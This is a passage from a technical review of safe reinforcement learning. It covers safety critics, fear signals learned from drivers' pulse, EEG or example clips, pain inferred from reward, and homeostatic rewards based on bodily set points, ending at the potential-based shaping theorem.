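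A critic that learns from everything the agent has done will rate even a cautious action as dangerous, because reckless actions followed it early in training. The researchers instead trained their critic on recent games in which its restrictions were already in force. While learning new tasks, the agent fell about 1% of the time in the lava test. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. When a simulated hand had to turn a cube, the agent with the critic dropped it least often, but the unrestricted agent got better at the task. These results all came after a practice phase in which failures were allowed.

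A critic can also underestimate danger, especially for actions that are rare in its training data. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately trained theirs to overestimate it. Each update raises the predicted chance of failure for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the replay buffer. The critic therefore rates an action the agent favours but has never tried as more dangerous than the data alone would suggest. In five simulated robot tasks, this cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't claim that an agent that learns only online can avoid such failures entirely.

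### Warnings that come too late or too early

Some systems use the critic to decide when to hand over control. In *Recovery RL* (2020), a separate recovery policy takes over when the critic's estimate of risk is too high. Such a system can still react too late, as the Cart-Pole agents did. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) tested a switch of this kind on a version of Cart-Pole, and every remaining mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over. One safety policy made no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst made more than 25. The mistakes may therefore be partly due to what the safety policy had learned to do in an emergency, and switching earlier might not fix that.

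Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, tested how far ahead a safety critic should predict. Their critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for a set number of time steps. The robot learned to walk on flat ground and then had to cope with uneven terrain and stronger pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. A horizon of 50 was harder to learn and tended to make the robot too cautious, which lowered its reward and sometimes its success rate. The fear radius involves the same trade-off, and no general formula gives the right setting.

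To train the critic, Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch from each buffer, so that the critic doesn't forget failures as they become rare. They give less weight to unsafe examples in which the failure was still far off, since those are less certain.

Their robot instead uses the warning to correct its actions. The program makes the smallest change that should keep the predicted safety from dropping too far, and trains the policy to need fewer corrections. It also combines several critics, giving more weight to the pessimistic ones, but makes a smaller correction when they disagree. In an unfamiliar situation, the pessimistic score therefore increases the correction while the disagreement reduces it. The robot still did better than one with no safety mechanism and one with a more short-sighted filter, but only in simulation.

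The threshold at which a fear response switches on can also make an agent too fearful. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) varied this threshold in a simulated walk along a pavement. They compare the resulting range of behaviour to human anxiety disorders.

### What the critic's number means

*EigenSafe* (2025) warns that many learned critics' scores are only proxies for the probability of staying safe and are not calibrated to it, so a threshold of 0.05 may not mean a 5% chance of failure. Discounting alone can cause this. Under the rule above, a state certain to lead to failure in twenty steps gets a score of 0.12.

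A critic can still be useful if it ranks states correctly. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested this ranking separately from how well the robot walked. The critic's average prediction had a rank correlation of 0.773 with the safety outcomes that followed, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. That is good enough for choosing which situations a robot should practise, which is how the researchers used it, but it doesn't determine where to set a cut-off for blocking actions.

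Some recent critics predict how severe a violation will be instead of how probable it is. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train a hazard critic on a fixed set of past data to predict the worst violation that will still happen if the agent behaves as safely as it can from now on. A state is infeasible if even the safest behaviour ends in a violation. The fear model, by contrast, marks any state that came shortly before a crash, including many from which the agent could have escaped.

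The hazard critic scores actions as well as states, so it can identify the action that would take the agent from a feasible state into an infeasible one. A warning limited to infeasible states would come too late to help. Keswani and colleagues tested their method on a standard collection of safety datasets, and it stayed within the cost limit on every task they tried. However, the critic learns only from actions in the data, so it may label a state infeasible because the data don't include the action that leads out of it.

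### When the dangers change

A permanent list of disasters works well as long as the same things stay dangerous. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose circumstances change. In one test, a simulated running robot loses a leg or gets it back every million steps, and must stay under a speed limit throughout. Existing methods generally either broke the limit or forgot what they had learned about earlier conditions.

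*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found a similar conflict between staying safe and remembering earlier tasks. An agent trained with an explicit cost limit forgot more than one trained with elastic weight consolidation, a technique that discourages changes to the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. But the second agent exceeded the speed limit because going faster earned more reward. After the researchers changed its reward function, it was nearly as safe as the cost-limited agent. Coursey and colleagues found that methods of this kind reduce the conflict but don't eliminate it.

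Neither study tested intrinsic fear, but its two lists could become outdated when a robot's body changes. A robot that has lost a leg may fall from a posture that appears thousands of times in its safe list, and the fear model would keep training on those old labels. After a repair, the robot may keep avoiding postures that are safe again.

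## Can the signal be learned without the agent suffering the harm?

Fear models and safety critics usually learn from the agent's own failures, which doesn't work for a robot that breaks the first time it falls. Researchers have therefore tried learning the signal from human drivers' physiological responses, short examples of dangerous behaviour, and the agent's own record of rewards. With the first two, a designer can train the signal before the agent has any accidents. The agent still has accidents while it learns to act on the signal, so these methods reduce harm but don't eliminate it. The reward record doesn't measure harm, so a signal learned from it doesn't require accidents either.

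### A driver's pulse

When people feel anxious, their bodies divert blood from the hands and feet to the vital organs and working muscles. A sensor on a finger detects this as a smaller pulse. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) turned this reaction into a reward for a simulated car.

Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering through a maze of walls and ramps in AirSim, a driving simulator. Each of the 101,734 recorded video frames was matched to the size of the driver's pulse on a scale from 0 to 1. McDuff and Kapoor trained an eight-layer convolutional network to predict the pulse size from the driver's view. The network predicted a small pulse, which indicates high stress, near walls and in tight turns. Its typical error on the last quarter of the recordings was 0.115. The error from random guessing was 0.21 higher, but that is an easy baseline to beat,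 and they report no comparison with always predicting the average pulse size.

The car was a deep Q-network that learned from a mixture of two rewards:

total reward = m × task reward + (1 − m) × predicted pulse

The car ignores the pulse when m = 1 and the task when m = 0. McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the episode with a task reward of −10.

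On all three tasks, a suitable mixture of the two rewards led to faster learning than either alone, averaged over ten runs. The best weight varied, but m = 0.25 generally worked well. This gives the pulse three times the weight of the task reward, before allowing for their different scales. The car avoided collisions by hardly moving when m was close to 0, and a high m made it better at the task but slower to learn.

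The signal helps because it comes early. In one recording, a driver swerved around an obstacle and hit a wall, and the pulse had begun to shrink before the impact. In Q-learning, a crash penalty spreads slowly, if at all, to the steps that led to the crash. The predicted pulse lowers the reward for those steps directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer from the crash which turn was the mistake. The signal also registers near misses, which incur no crash penalty.

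Some of the benefit may come simply from rewarding survival. The predicted pulse is never negative, so the car earns something for every step it survives, and a fixed bonus per step would also discourage crashes. McDuff and Kapoor compared the pulse with another reward that is never negative, 1 − exp(−distance to the nearest wall), and the pulse did better, which suggests that the network contributed more than a survival bonus. But they ran this comparison only on the speed task and used the weight that suited the pulse. The wall reward also flattens out quickly. If the distance is in metres, it already reaches 0.95 at three metres, so it gives the car little early warning.

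They also tried phasing the pulse out by setting m = 1 − 1/N in episode N, so the pulse supplied the whole reward in the first episode, half in the second and a tenth in the tenth. On the speed task, the car went longer between collisions than it did with m fixed at 0.25. The pulse's effect lasted surprisingly long given how quickly it was phased out.

All these driving results come from a network trained on one man's pulse, which had the largest test error (0.189) of the four trained on a single person. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other three. If so, the car may need only a rough prediction of when a driver would tense up.

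### From pulse to brain waves

*Visceral Machines* is now mainly of historical interest, but several groups have developed its idea. In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a similar network on about 64,000 frames from five people to predict when drivers would smile. They wanted a car that explored, and hoped smiles would mark places worth seeing.

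Their car started with a policy copied from a human driver. At each step, the program added the predicted smile, or the predicted pulse, to the policy's score for each steering angle and chose the angle with the highest total. The signal therefore directly influenced the choice of action, not a reward. Zadok and colleagues had also tried reinforcement learning for the comparison methods, but those cars crashed much sooner. Each car then drove for 2,000 seconds, restarting after every collision.

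| Steering | Seconds between collisions | Collisions | Area covered per second (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy alone | 52.9 | 38 | 13.8 |
| Copied policy and pulse | 87.6 | 23 | 10.9 |
| Copied policy and smiles | 79.8 | 27 | 13.3 |

The pulse signal produced the car that collided least, but that car also explored the least. The smile signal prevented nearly as many collisions with little reduction in the area covered, which is some evidence against the idea that the pulse signal works because it detects danger specifically. Perhaps people both relax and smile when the road ahead is open.

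In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) replaced the pulse with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Twenty people drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. The researchers looked for the P3, a peak in activity 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. They trained a small network to predict from the scene whether the driver would have a strong P3, and it was right 82% of the time on data with equal numbers of strong and weak responses.

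The predicted response then became a penalty in CARLA, another driving simulator. The car also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 for standing still, which discourages it from staying safe by barely moving, as McDuff and Kapoor saw. In the emergency-braking test, the car scored 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the same learning method without the brain signal. A third car scored 66 using a reward model trained on three people's choices between pairs of video clips, which took about ten hours' work. The scores of 79 and 66 had standard deviations of 31 and 39, so the difference between them could easily be chance. In a left-turn test, the three cars' scores were closer, at 57, 45 and 49 respectively.

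The predictor works only in the scenario its training data came from. Reading brain signals directly has become quite accurate. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.953 (with each class weighted equally) for predicting risk from passengers' EEG. It still calls for more participants and for models that transfer better between people.

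Better decoding doesn't show what the signal means. Zhuang and colleagues found a much weaker response when an automatic system handled the braking and the driver only steered. The car ahead braked in both cases, so the response depended on what the driver had to do. The P3 also grows with mental effort. A car that learns to avoid the P3 may avoid difficult but necessary manoeuvres, such as joining fast traffic, and ignore a danger that drivers find routine.

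### Thirty-eight examples of danger

Sanchez and colleagues, whose fear threshold came up earlier, tried to give an agent the equivalent of a parent's warning. They tested this in Miniworld's Sidewalk environment, where the agent has a first-person view and has to follow a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode with no penalty, so the reward does not mark stepping into the road as a mistake.

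The examples were sequences of three steps. In 38 dangerous examples, an agent started somewhere safe and moved towards the road. In another 38, it moved in some other direction. Sanchez and colleagues trained a memory network on both sets. The network turns the last three images into a list of numbers, compares the list with what it has stored, and outputs the probability that the agent is doing what the dangerous examples show. If the probability is above the fear threshold, the program subtracts a penalty proportional to that probability. The agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly.

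Episodes could last up to 150 steps. The agents almost never reached the goal, so episode length is roughly how long the agent survived.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 29.6 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 6.2 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 3.6 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 9.5 |

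The single-image agent, an earlier design by the same group, shows how a fear signal can backfire. It compares only the current view with the stored examples, and it lost about half a point per step wherever it went. Death stopped the losses, so walking into the road became the best available policy. The predicted pulse has the opposite bias because it rewards the car for every step it survives. Before training an agent on a learned cost, a designer should check what return the agent gets by ending the episode immediately.

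With sequences, the penalty became specific enough to help. At a threshold of 0.25, even a loose resemblance to the examples triggers it. Sanchez and colleagues show one such agent retreating to a spot with no penalty and keeping away from anything that looked like danger. They compare this to anxiety disorders, citing a theory that anxious people remember irrelevant features of a threat and so feel at risk all the time. At 0.95, only a close match triggers the penalty, and the agents took more risks and died sooner than agents with no fear. They also collected more penalty than the agents at 0.25, despite the stricter test, so they must have spent more time doing almost exactly the dangerous things shown in the examples.

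The evidence for a steady progression from bold to anxious is thin. Sanchez and colleagues write that the lowest threshold generally gave the longest episodes, but in their figures the middle threshold did. They ran each setting only five times. None of the agents learned the task. Their average task reward was at most 0.001, while an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy reached 0.769. Because the anxious agents had almost no success to lose, the experiment can't show how much useful behaviour a low threshold prevents.

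The network also isn't told why an example is dangerous. If every dangerous clip contains grey tarmac, the network may learn to penalise grey tarmac, including a car park the agent has to cross. More varied clips would help, as would safe clips that contain tarmac. Sanchez and colleagues warn that unbalanced examples could likewise teach an agent to avoid particular groups of people. Their theory includes a factor for how far to trust whoever supplied the examples, but they set it to 1, meaning full trust, such as a young child might have in a parent. An agent with that setting would also believe examples chosen to mislead it.

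### When disappointment counts as pain

The simplest source of a cost signal is the reward the agent already gets. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) built an agent that infers from its own "happiness" whether it is in pain. Happiness is a weighted sum of up to three terms: the reward, how the reward compares with what the agent expected, and how it compares with a fixed aspiration level. A negative total counts as a noxious reading, and any other total counts as a harmless one.

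The agent feeds these readings into a hidden Markov model, which treats them as imperfect evidence of which of two hidden states the agent is in, pain or no pain. In the normal version, a noxious reading has a probability of 0.8 in the pain state and 0.1 otherwise, and pain lasts from one step to the next with a probability of 0.3. One noxious reading then raises the estimated probability of pain from 0.22 to about 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.75. A harmless reading after that cuts it to 0.08. The agent multiplies this probability by a cost weight and subtracts the product from its happiness, and Q-learning uses the result as the reward.

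In the chronic version, pain lasts with a probability of 0.8. A noxious reading has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so the readings don't help the agent tell whether it is in pain. The estimate stays at about 0.78 whatever happens, so chronic pain in this model only adds a fixed penalty to every step.

Petrowski and Gašić tested the agents on a seven-by-seven grid, where one square holds food worth 1 per step and nothing can hurt the agent. In one version, the food stays in place for 2,500 steps. In the other, the agent has 5,000 steps and the food moves to a different corner every 1,250. The table gives the average food collected by the best agent of each kind.

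| What happiness includes | Food | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | stays | 1,859 | 2,280 | 2,266 |
| Reward only | moves | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Aspiration only | stays | 2,272 | 2,269 | 2,270 |
| Aspiration only | moves | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |

Petrowski and Gašić credit the improvement to self-awareness, but the results suggest that pain helps simply by acting as a fixed penalty. When happiness includes only the reward, it can't be negative, because every reward is 0 or 1. Even the normal agent then never gets a noxious reading, and its estimate of pain settles at about 0.05. In the first two rows, both kinds of pain are fixed penalties, and neither agent infers anything useful about itself. Comparing the reward with an aspiration level also subtracts a fixed amount, and agents that already did this gained almost nothing from pain.

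A fixed charge can still help an agent explore. If values start at 0, as they usually do, each fruitless step lowers the value of a tried action below that of an untried one, so the agent tries something new. The charge also helps when the food moves. The best agent without pain builds up high values around the food's old corner, and with the settings Petrowski and Gašić used, each further visit to the empty square lowers that square's value by less than 1%. The best chronic agent gets 0.7 for food and loses about 0.7 to the charge, so sitting on the food is worth roughly nothing and the agent has little to unlearn.

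Petrowski and Gašić compare a similar agent with chronic pain, whose well-being rose to zero only when it was on the food, to someone who takes a drug for relief. The subtraction explains this pattern without the analogy, and it also explains why the amount subtracted matters so much. When happiness included both reward and expectations, chronic pain produced some of the worst agents in the search as well as the best.

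When happiness includes expectations, the normal agent's pain does respond to events, but only to disappointment. Unlike the injury model of Mahajan and colleagues, the grid contains no damage to detect. In a world with damage, an agent could be in "pain" on a safe square because food was late, and feel none while something slowly destroyed its motors.

### Discomfort at the unfamiliar

*Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (Nakamura, 2026) derives a cost signal from the agent's own activity, without using reward. The agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Its "body" is a reservoir, a network whose internal activity reflects the recent history of play. Nakamura first gets the network used to a cooperative partner. The agent's discomfort, which serves as the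 cost signal, then rises when the network's activity or output departs from its running average, or when its output differs from tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

This discomfort shifts control from the reservoir to tit-for-tat, much as a safety critic can trigger a switch to a recovery policy. The reservoir normally has an 85% weight in choosing each move. When the partner starts to cheat, the reservoir's weight falls to 5% within five rounds. Over 1,750 rounds, the agent scored 5,105 on average, compared with 5,070 for tit-for-tat alone, a statistically significant advantage of less than 1%.

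This works without anyone labeling harm, but the signal detects change rather than harm. Nakamura points out that an agent with the same design could get used to cheating, and a partner who turned friendly would then cause discomfort. The running averages also move 2% of the way towards the current value each round. After 50 rounds of a steady new condition, they have moved about 64% of the way, so part of the discomfort fades even if the condition is still bad.

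### The same corridor, four signals

Each source would give the delivery robot, with its hot short cut and its cool detour, a different idea of what to avoid.

| Source of the signal | What the designer needs first | A likely false alarm | A danger it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | People's reactions, matched to what the robot's camera sees | A narrow but cool corridor | Heat that doesn't show on camera |
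| Examples | Short clips, labelled dangerous or safe | A cool corridor that looks like the hot one | A hazard unlike any in the clips |
| The agent's rewards | Only the task reward | A cool corridor that pays less than expected | The hot corridor, because it pays well |
| Departure from habit | A period of normal operation | A freshly painted corridor | Heat the robot has got used to |

If a sensor can measure the harm in time to act, the designer should use it. For a furnace, a thermometer would work better than any of the four signals. Learned substitutes make more sense for dangers that no single sensor captures, such as taking a bend too fast in traffic. There the human and example-based signals have an advantage, because a designer can test them on recordings before the agent moves. In the driving studies, McDuff and Kapoor measured how well their network predicted a pulse, and Zhuang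 and colleagues measured how well theirs predicted a brain response. Neither group ran the most useful test, which would have measured how reliably the prediction picked out the seconds before a crash.

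## How do bodily needs become a reward?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning uses one formula to compute an agent's reward from the state of its body. In a delivery robot, a thermometer measures how hot the motors are, and the formula determines how much that heat matters and how it compares with a low battery. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

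The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a theory of reinforcement learning.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body as a list of numbers, h₁ to h_N, one for each variable the agent has to regulate. Each variable has a set point, h*, which is its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

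D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls, D(now) − D(next). If the drive rises, the reward is negative. The exponents n and m control the drive's shape, and when both are 2, D is the straight-line distance. The drive is the internal cost signal, and the basic theory has no separate task reward.

Suppose an agent needs food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2. If only one need is unmet, the drive is the square of that deficit. Each meal supplies 2 units of food.

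| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before the meal | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 6.1 |

The same meal gives a reward of 12 to a very hungry agent, 4 to a slightly hungry one, and −4 to a full one, because it pushes the full agent's body past its set point. Severe thirst roughly halves the meal's reward for the very hungry agent. Keramati and Gutkin relate this effect to experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

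These effects depend on the shape of the drive function. With n = m = 2 and no thirst, the meal would give a reward of 2 at either level of hunger.

### The cap on total reward

Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum) and the total reward is the first drive minus the last. The final drive can't be less than 0, so an agent that starts with a drive of 16 can't collect more than 16 in total, however long it runs. It also can't increase its total by letting itself get hungry and then eating, because getting hungry subtracts exactly as much reward as eating adds back.

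An example with three agents shows an awkward consequence of the cancellation. Each agent starts with a drive of 16 and reaches 0 four steps later, but by a different path.

| Path | Drive after each step | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Waits, then eats | 16, 16, 16, 0 | 16 | 11.7 |
| Gets hungrier, then eats | 36, 36, 36, 0 | 16 | 6.2 |

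With no discounting, all three get the same total, even though the last one spent three steps close to starvation. Discounting separates them because a late meal no longer makes up for early hunger. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the discounted total equals

D₀ − (1 − γ) [ D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + … ]

The agent can't change its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of later drives as small as possible. When γ = 1, the factor in front of the bracket is 0 and the path doesn't affect the total reward.

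Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount future rewards. But the problem arises only because the reward is a difference between drives, a form closely related to potential-based shaping. A designer could instead penalize the agent at every step by its current drive, which would distinguish the three paths without discounting. The proof shows that this particular reward needs discounting, which is weaker evidence about why animals discount than Keramati and Gutkin suggest.

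The formula also doesn't reward survival as such. An agent already at its set points can expect at most zero total reward from then on, so it loses nothing if the episode ends there. The formula penalizes death only if the agent has to pass through a state of high drive before dying.

### What the agent still has to learn

The designer specifies the needs, their set points and the shape of the drive function. The agent learns the values of states and actions, where a state includes the condition of its body and its surroundings.

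An agent can learn to act before a need arises, which Hull's theory struggled to explain. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers their body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because it reduced the total deviation from normal temperature over the day.

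The agent may also have to learn what food does to its body. Digestion takes time, so in this theory the reward depends on an estimate, based on taste, of how the food will affect the body. This estimate can come from evolution or experience. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered directly to the stomach. The estimate can also be wrong. Saccharin tastes nourishing but contains no calories, so its estimated benefit is too high.

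In a model-based version, the agent also learns to predict the outcome of each action and computes the reward from that prediction and its current needs. Yoshida and colleagues suggest an intermediate design in which the agent starts with a model of how its body changes, much as people can tell when they will next be hungry, but has to learn where to find food.

A reward based on several needs also requires a way to rank them. An earlier system by Konidaris and Barto gave each drive a weight that changed over time. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) objects that animals have no outside source for such priorities. That may be unfair, because *Hedonic Value*, by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, describes the same system as learning its priorities from experience. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, the ranking comes from the shape of the drive,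 which rises more steeply for larger deficits. The designer still determines how needs are ranked by choosing that shape, though this is less visible.

Cos and colleagues built an agent with drives for hunger, fatigue and curiosity. In their easiest environment, its choices came to match its most urgent drive 72% of the time, up from about 20%. They attribute the other 28% to the agent taking 20% of its actions at random. But with three behaviours to choose from, a random choice matches the most urgent drive about a third of the time, so randomness accounts for only about 13 of those 28 percentage points. The agent seems to have learned something besides serving its most urgent drive first.

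### The reward paradox

In a video game, the program sends the agent its score, but nothing in nature does this for an animal. An animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself whether they are good. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the reward paradox and concludes that natural rewards must be intrinsic.

The usual answer is that evolution produced the reward function by wiring the brain to turn certain sensations into pleasure or pain. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger. They find it less convincing as an account of the value of a hamburger, which also depends on whether the person is nervous about an exam or is a committed vegetarian. A defender of the standard theory could treat hunger as one more fact about the environment, but a moral conviction is harder to treat that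 way.

This argument shows where the reward has to be computed but reveals little about the formula. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can include hunger in its state and have a reward that depends on it, using the same mathematics as a homeostatic agent. Homeostatic theory adds a rule for calculating that reward from set points. The theory must then explain where set points come from rather than where rewards come from, which may be easier, since a biologist can measure the temperature a body maintains.

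Juechems and Summerfield extend the rule to goals that people acquire, such as financial stability or professional status. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Players tended to add whichever animal they had fewer of, and activity in one part of the brain tracked how far each choice restored the balance. But the game paid players according to the smaller of the two animal counts, so a player who cared only about money would also have kept the counts balanced. Juechems and Summerfield concede that converting both animals into money limits what the study can show. They also accept that people and animals do some things purely for pleasure, such as eating dessert when full.

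### A simulated animal that has to eat

Early homeostatic agents chose among a few actions. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated four-legged animal that had to control eight joints to reach its food. The animal had two nutrient levels, red and blue, and walked around a walled field with ten balls of each kind of food. The drive was the sum of the squared deviations of the nutrient levels from their set points, and the reward was 100 times the fall in drive.

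An episode ended if either nutrient moved more than 1 unit from its set point, or after 60,000 steps (50 minutes of simulated time). Without food, an animal that started at its set points would die in under six minutes. Each ball supplied enough of one nutrient for about 33 seconds.

The researchers wanted to know whether the animal's long-term diet would resemble that of real animals. Biologists study real animals' diets by offering them a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients and measuring how much they eat. Species differ in how they compromise. Some stop when their total intake is as close as possible to the ideal. Others stop when their excess of one nutrient equals their shortfall of the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the other.

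Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues reproduced all three patterns by changing the simulated metabolism without changing the reward formula. For the second pattern, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other. For the third, they held the red nutrient at its set point, which makes the result almost inevitable. They could also shift the animal's long-term diet by changing the weights on its two needs. This is more useful to an engineer because it could help predict what a household robot with competing needs will do over several weeks.

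The animal's movements depended on both hunger and small penalties for effort and for tilting the body, which the researchers added to the reward to make training easier. Unlike the drive, these penalties don't cancel over time.

### When one agent's need becomes another's

A homeostatic agent has no built-in reason to help anyone else. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests what would make such an agent help. In its simplest environment, one agent, the Possessor, controls all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to a Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it is fed. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

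Some Possessors had only their own drive, and some could also see the Partner's energy. For others, Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

A last group had both the coupling and the ability to see the Partner's energy. Possessors helped only in the two groups with coupling. Coupled Possessors that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food indiscriminately, while those that could see it passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low. Coupling was also necessary for helping in a corridor where the Possessor had to fetch and carry the food, and in an open field where either agent could become too weak to move.

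An uncoupled Possessor lets the Partner starve even though this ends the episode for both. If the Possessor always eats, its energy stays high and its drive never changes, so its future homeostatic reward is zero whether or not the episode continues. An agent that earned points for every step would have a selfish reason to keep the Partner alive.

In this environment, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. With a coupling weight of 0.5, feeding a hungry Partner therefore gives a well-fed Possessor a reward of 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47, while the 10% risk of becoming hungry itself lowers its expected reward by about 0.29. For a Possessor that looks one step ahead, passing is better at any coupling weight above 0.1. If both agents are hungry, the Possessor does better to eat first unless the weight is above 1.

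Yoshida and Man then hid the Partner's energy in the corridor and gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to decode its own expressions and applied the same decoder to the Partner's. Agents that used the decoder only to observe the Partner lasted about 350 steps, roughly how long an unfed Partner would survive from its set point. Coupled agents lasted 2,147 steps on average, and those with both coupling and observation lasted 2,625 to 2,812. The method relies on both agents having the same expressions for the same needs. Coupled agents did fairly well even with an untrained decoder, averaging 1,125 to 1,628 steps, and Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation for this.

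Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found a similar result with a different kind of agent, which plans ahead using only its own predicted internal state. Helping stopped when Sanyal turned off the coupling or gave the agent shuffled information about its partner. In a one-step food-sharing task, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it at a coupling weight of about 0.91, so a weight that produces helping in one environment may be far too low in another. When the agents used up energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue.

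The result probably extends beyond bodily needs. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) finds that cooperation depends mainly on how much weight an agent gives to its partner's welfare, and argues that any design that handles predicting a partner and valuing the partner's outcomes separately should behave the same way. Yoshida and Man's agents learned how to help, but their reward already included the Partner's need.

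### Does having enough make an agent less extreme?

An agent with a set point for food has no reason to collect food forever. The shape of the drive function can also make the agent avoid risk. With n = 4 and m = 2, a certain deviation of 2 in one need gives a drive of 4, while an even chance of a deviation of 0 or 4 gives an average drive of 8. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent accordingly learned to prefer a steady food supply to a variable one with the same average.

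They also claim that such an agent avoids extreme states without having to visit them. They started an agent 30 units from its set point with no knowledge of which actions were good, and let it move one unit at a time. Over a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. A long run in the wrong direction is unlikely at first, and each step outwards is punished, which makes the next one less likely. But among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the worst reached 61 units. If the lethal limit had been 50, at least one would have died. The protection also depends on steps being small and reversible, so it doesn't extend to an agent that can walk off a cliff.

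The cap on reward disappears once the reward includes anything besides the drive. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for each tasty meal. The total reward then grows with the number of meals, and the agent settles above its set point. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. For meals of 2 units and a bonus of 4, this is an increase of one unit.

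Most useful robots would have such an extra term, because someone wants them to do a job. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) proposes subtracting a weighted homeostatic cost from the task reward, with a preferred range for each variable instead of a single set point. He suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal instability. But a large enough task reward would still outweigh the cost, as it did for the delivery robot. To prevent this, the cost would have to grow without limit as a variable approached a dangerous value.

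Even a purely homeostatic agent may behave in extreme ways when it is far from its set points. Yoshida and colleagues point out that it can accept a large deviation now to avoid a longer one later, as a body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection. A limited need also doesn't always make an animal cautious. Juechems and Summerfield cite birds that take more risks to find food at dusk, when a safe but small meal wouldn't get them through a cold night.

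## Does an internal cost change what the agent prefers, or only how fast it learns?

If a homeostatic agent doesn't discount future rewards, getting hungry and then eating leaves its total reward unchanged, because the reward from eating cancels the penalty from hunger. If later rewards always cancel an internal cost in this way, the cost can affect how the agent learns but not which policy is best. Otherwise, the best policy may change.

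### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add to a task. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

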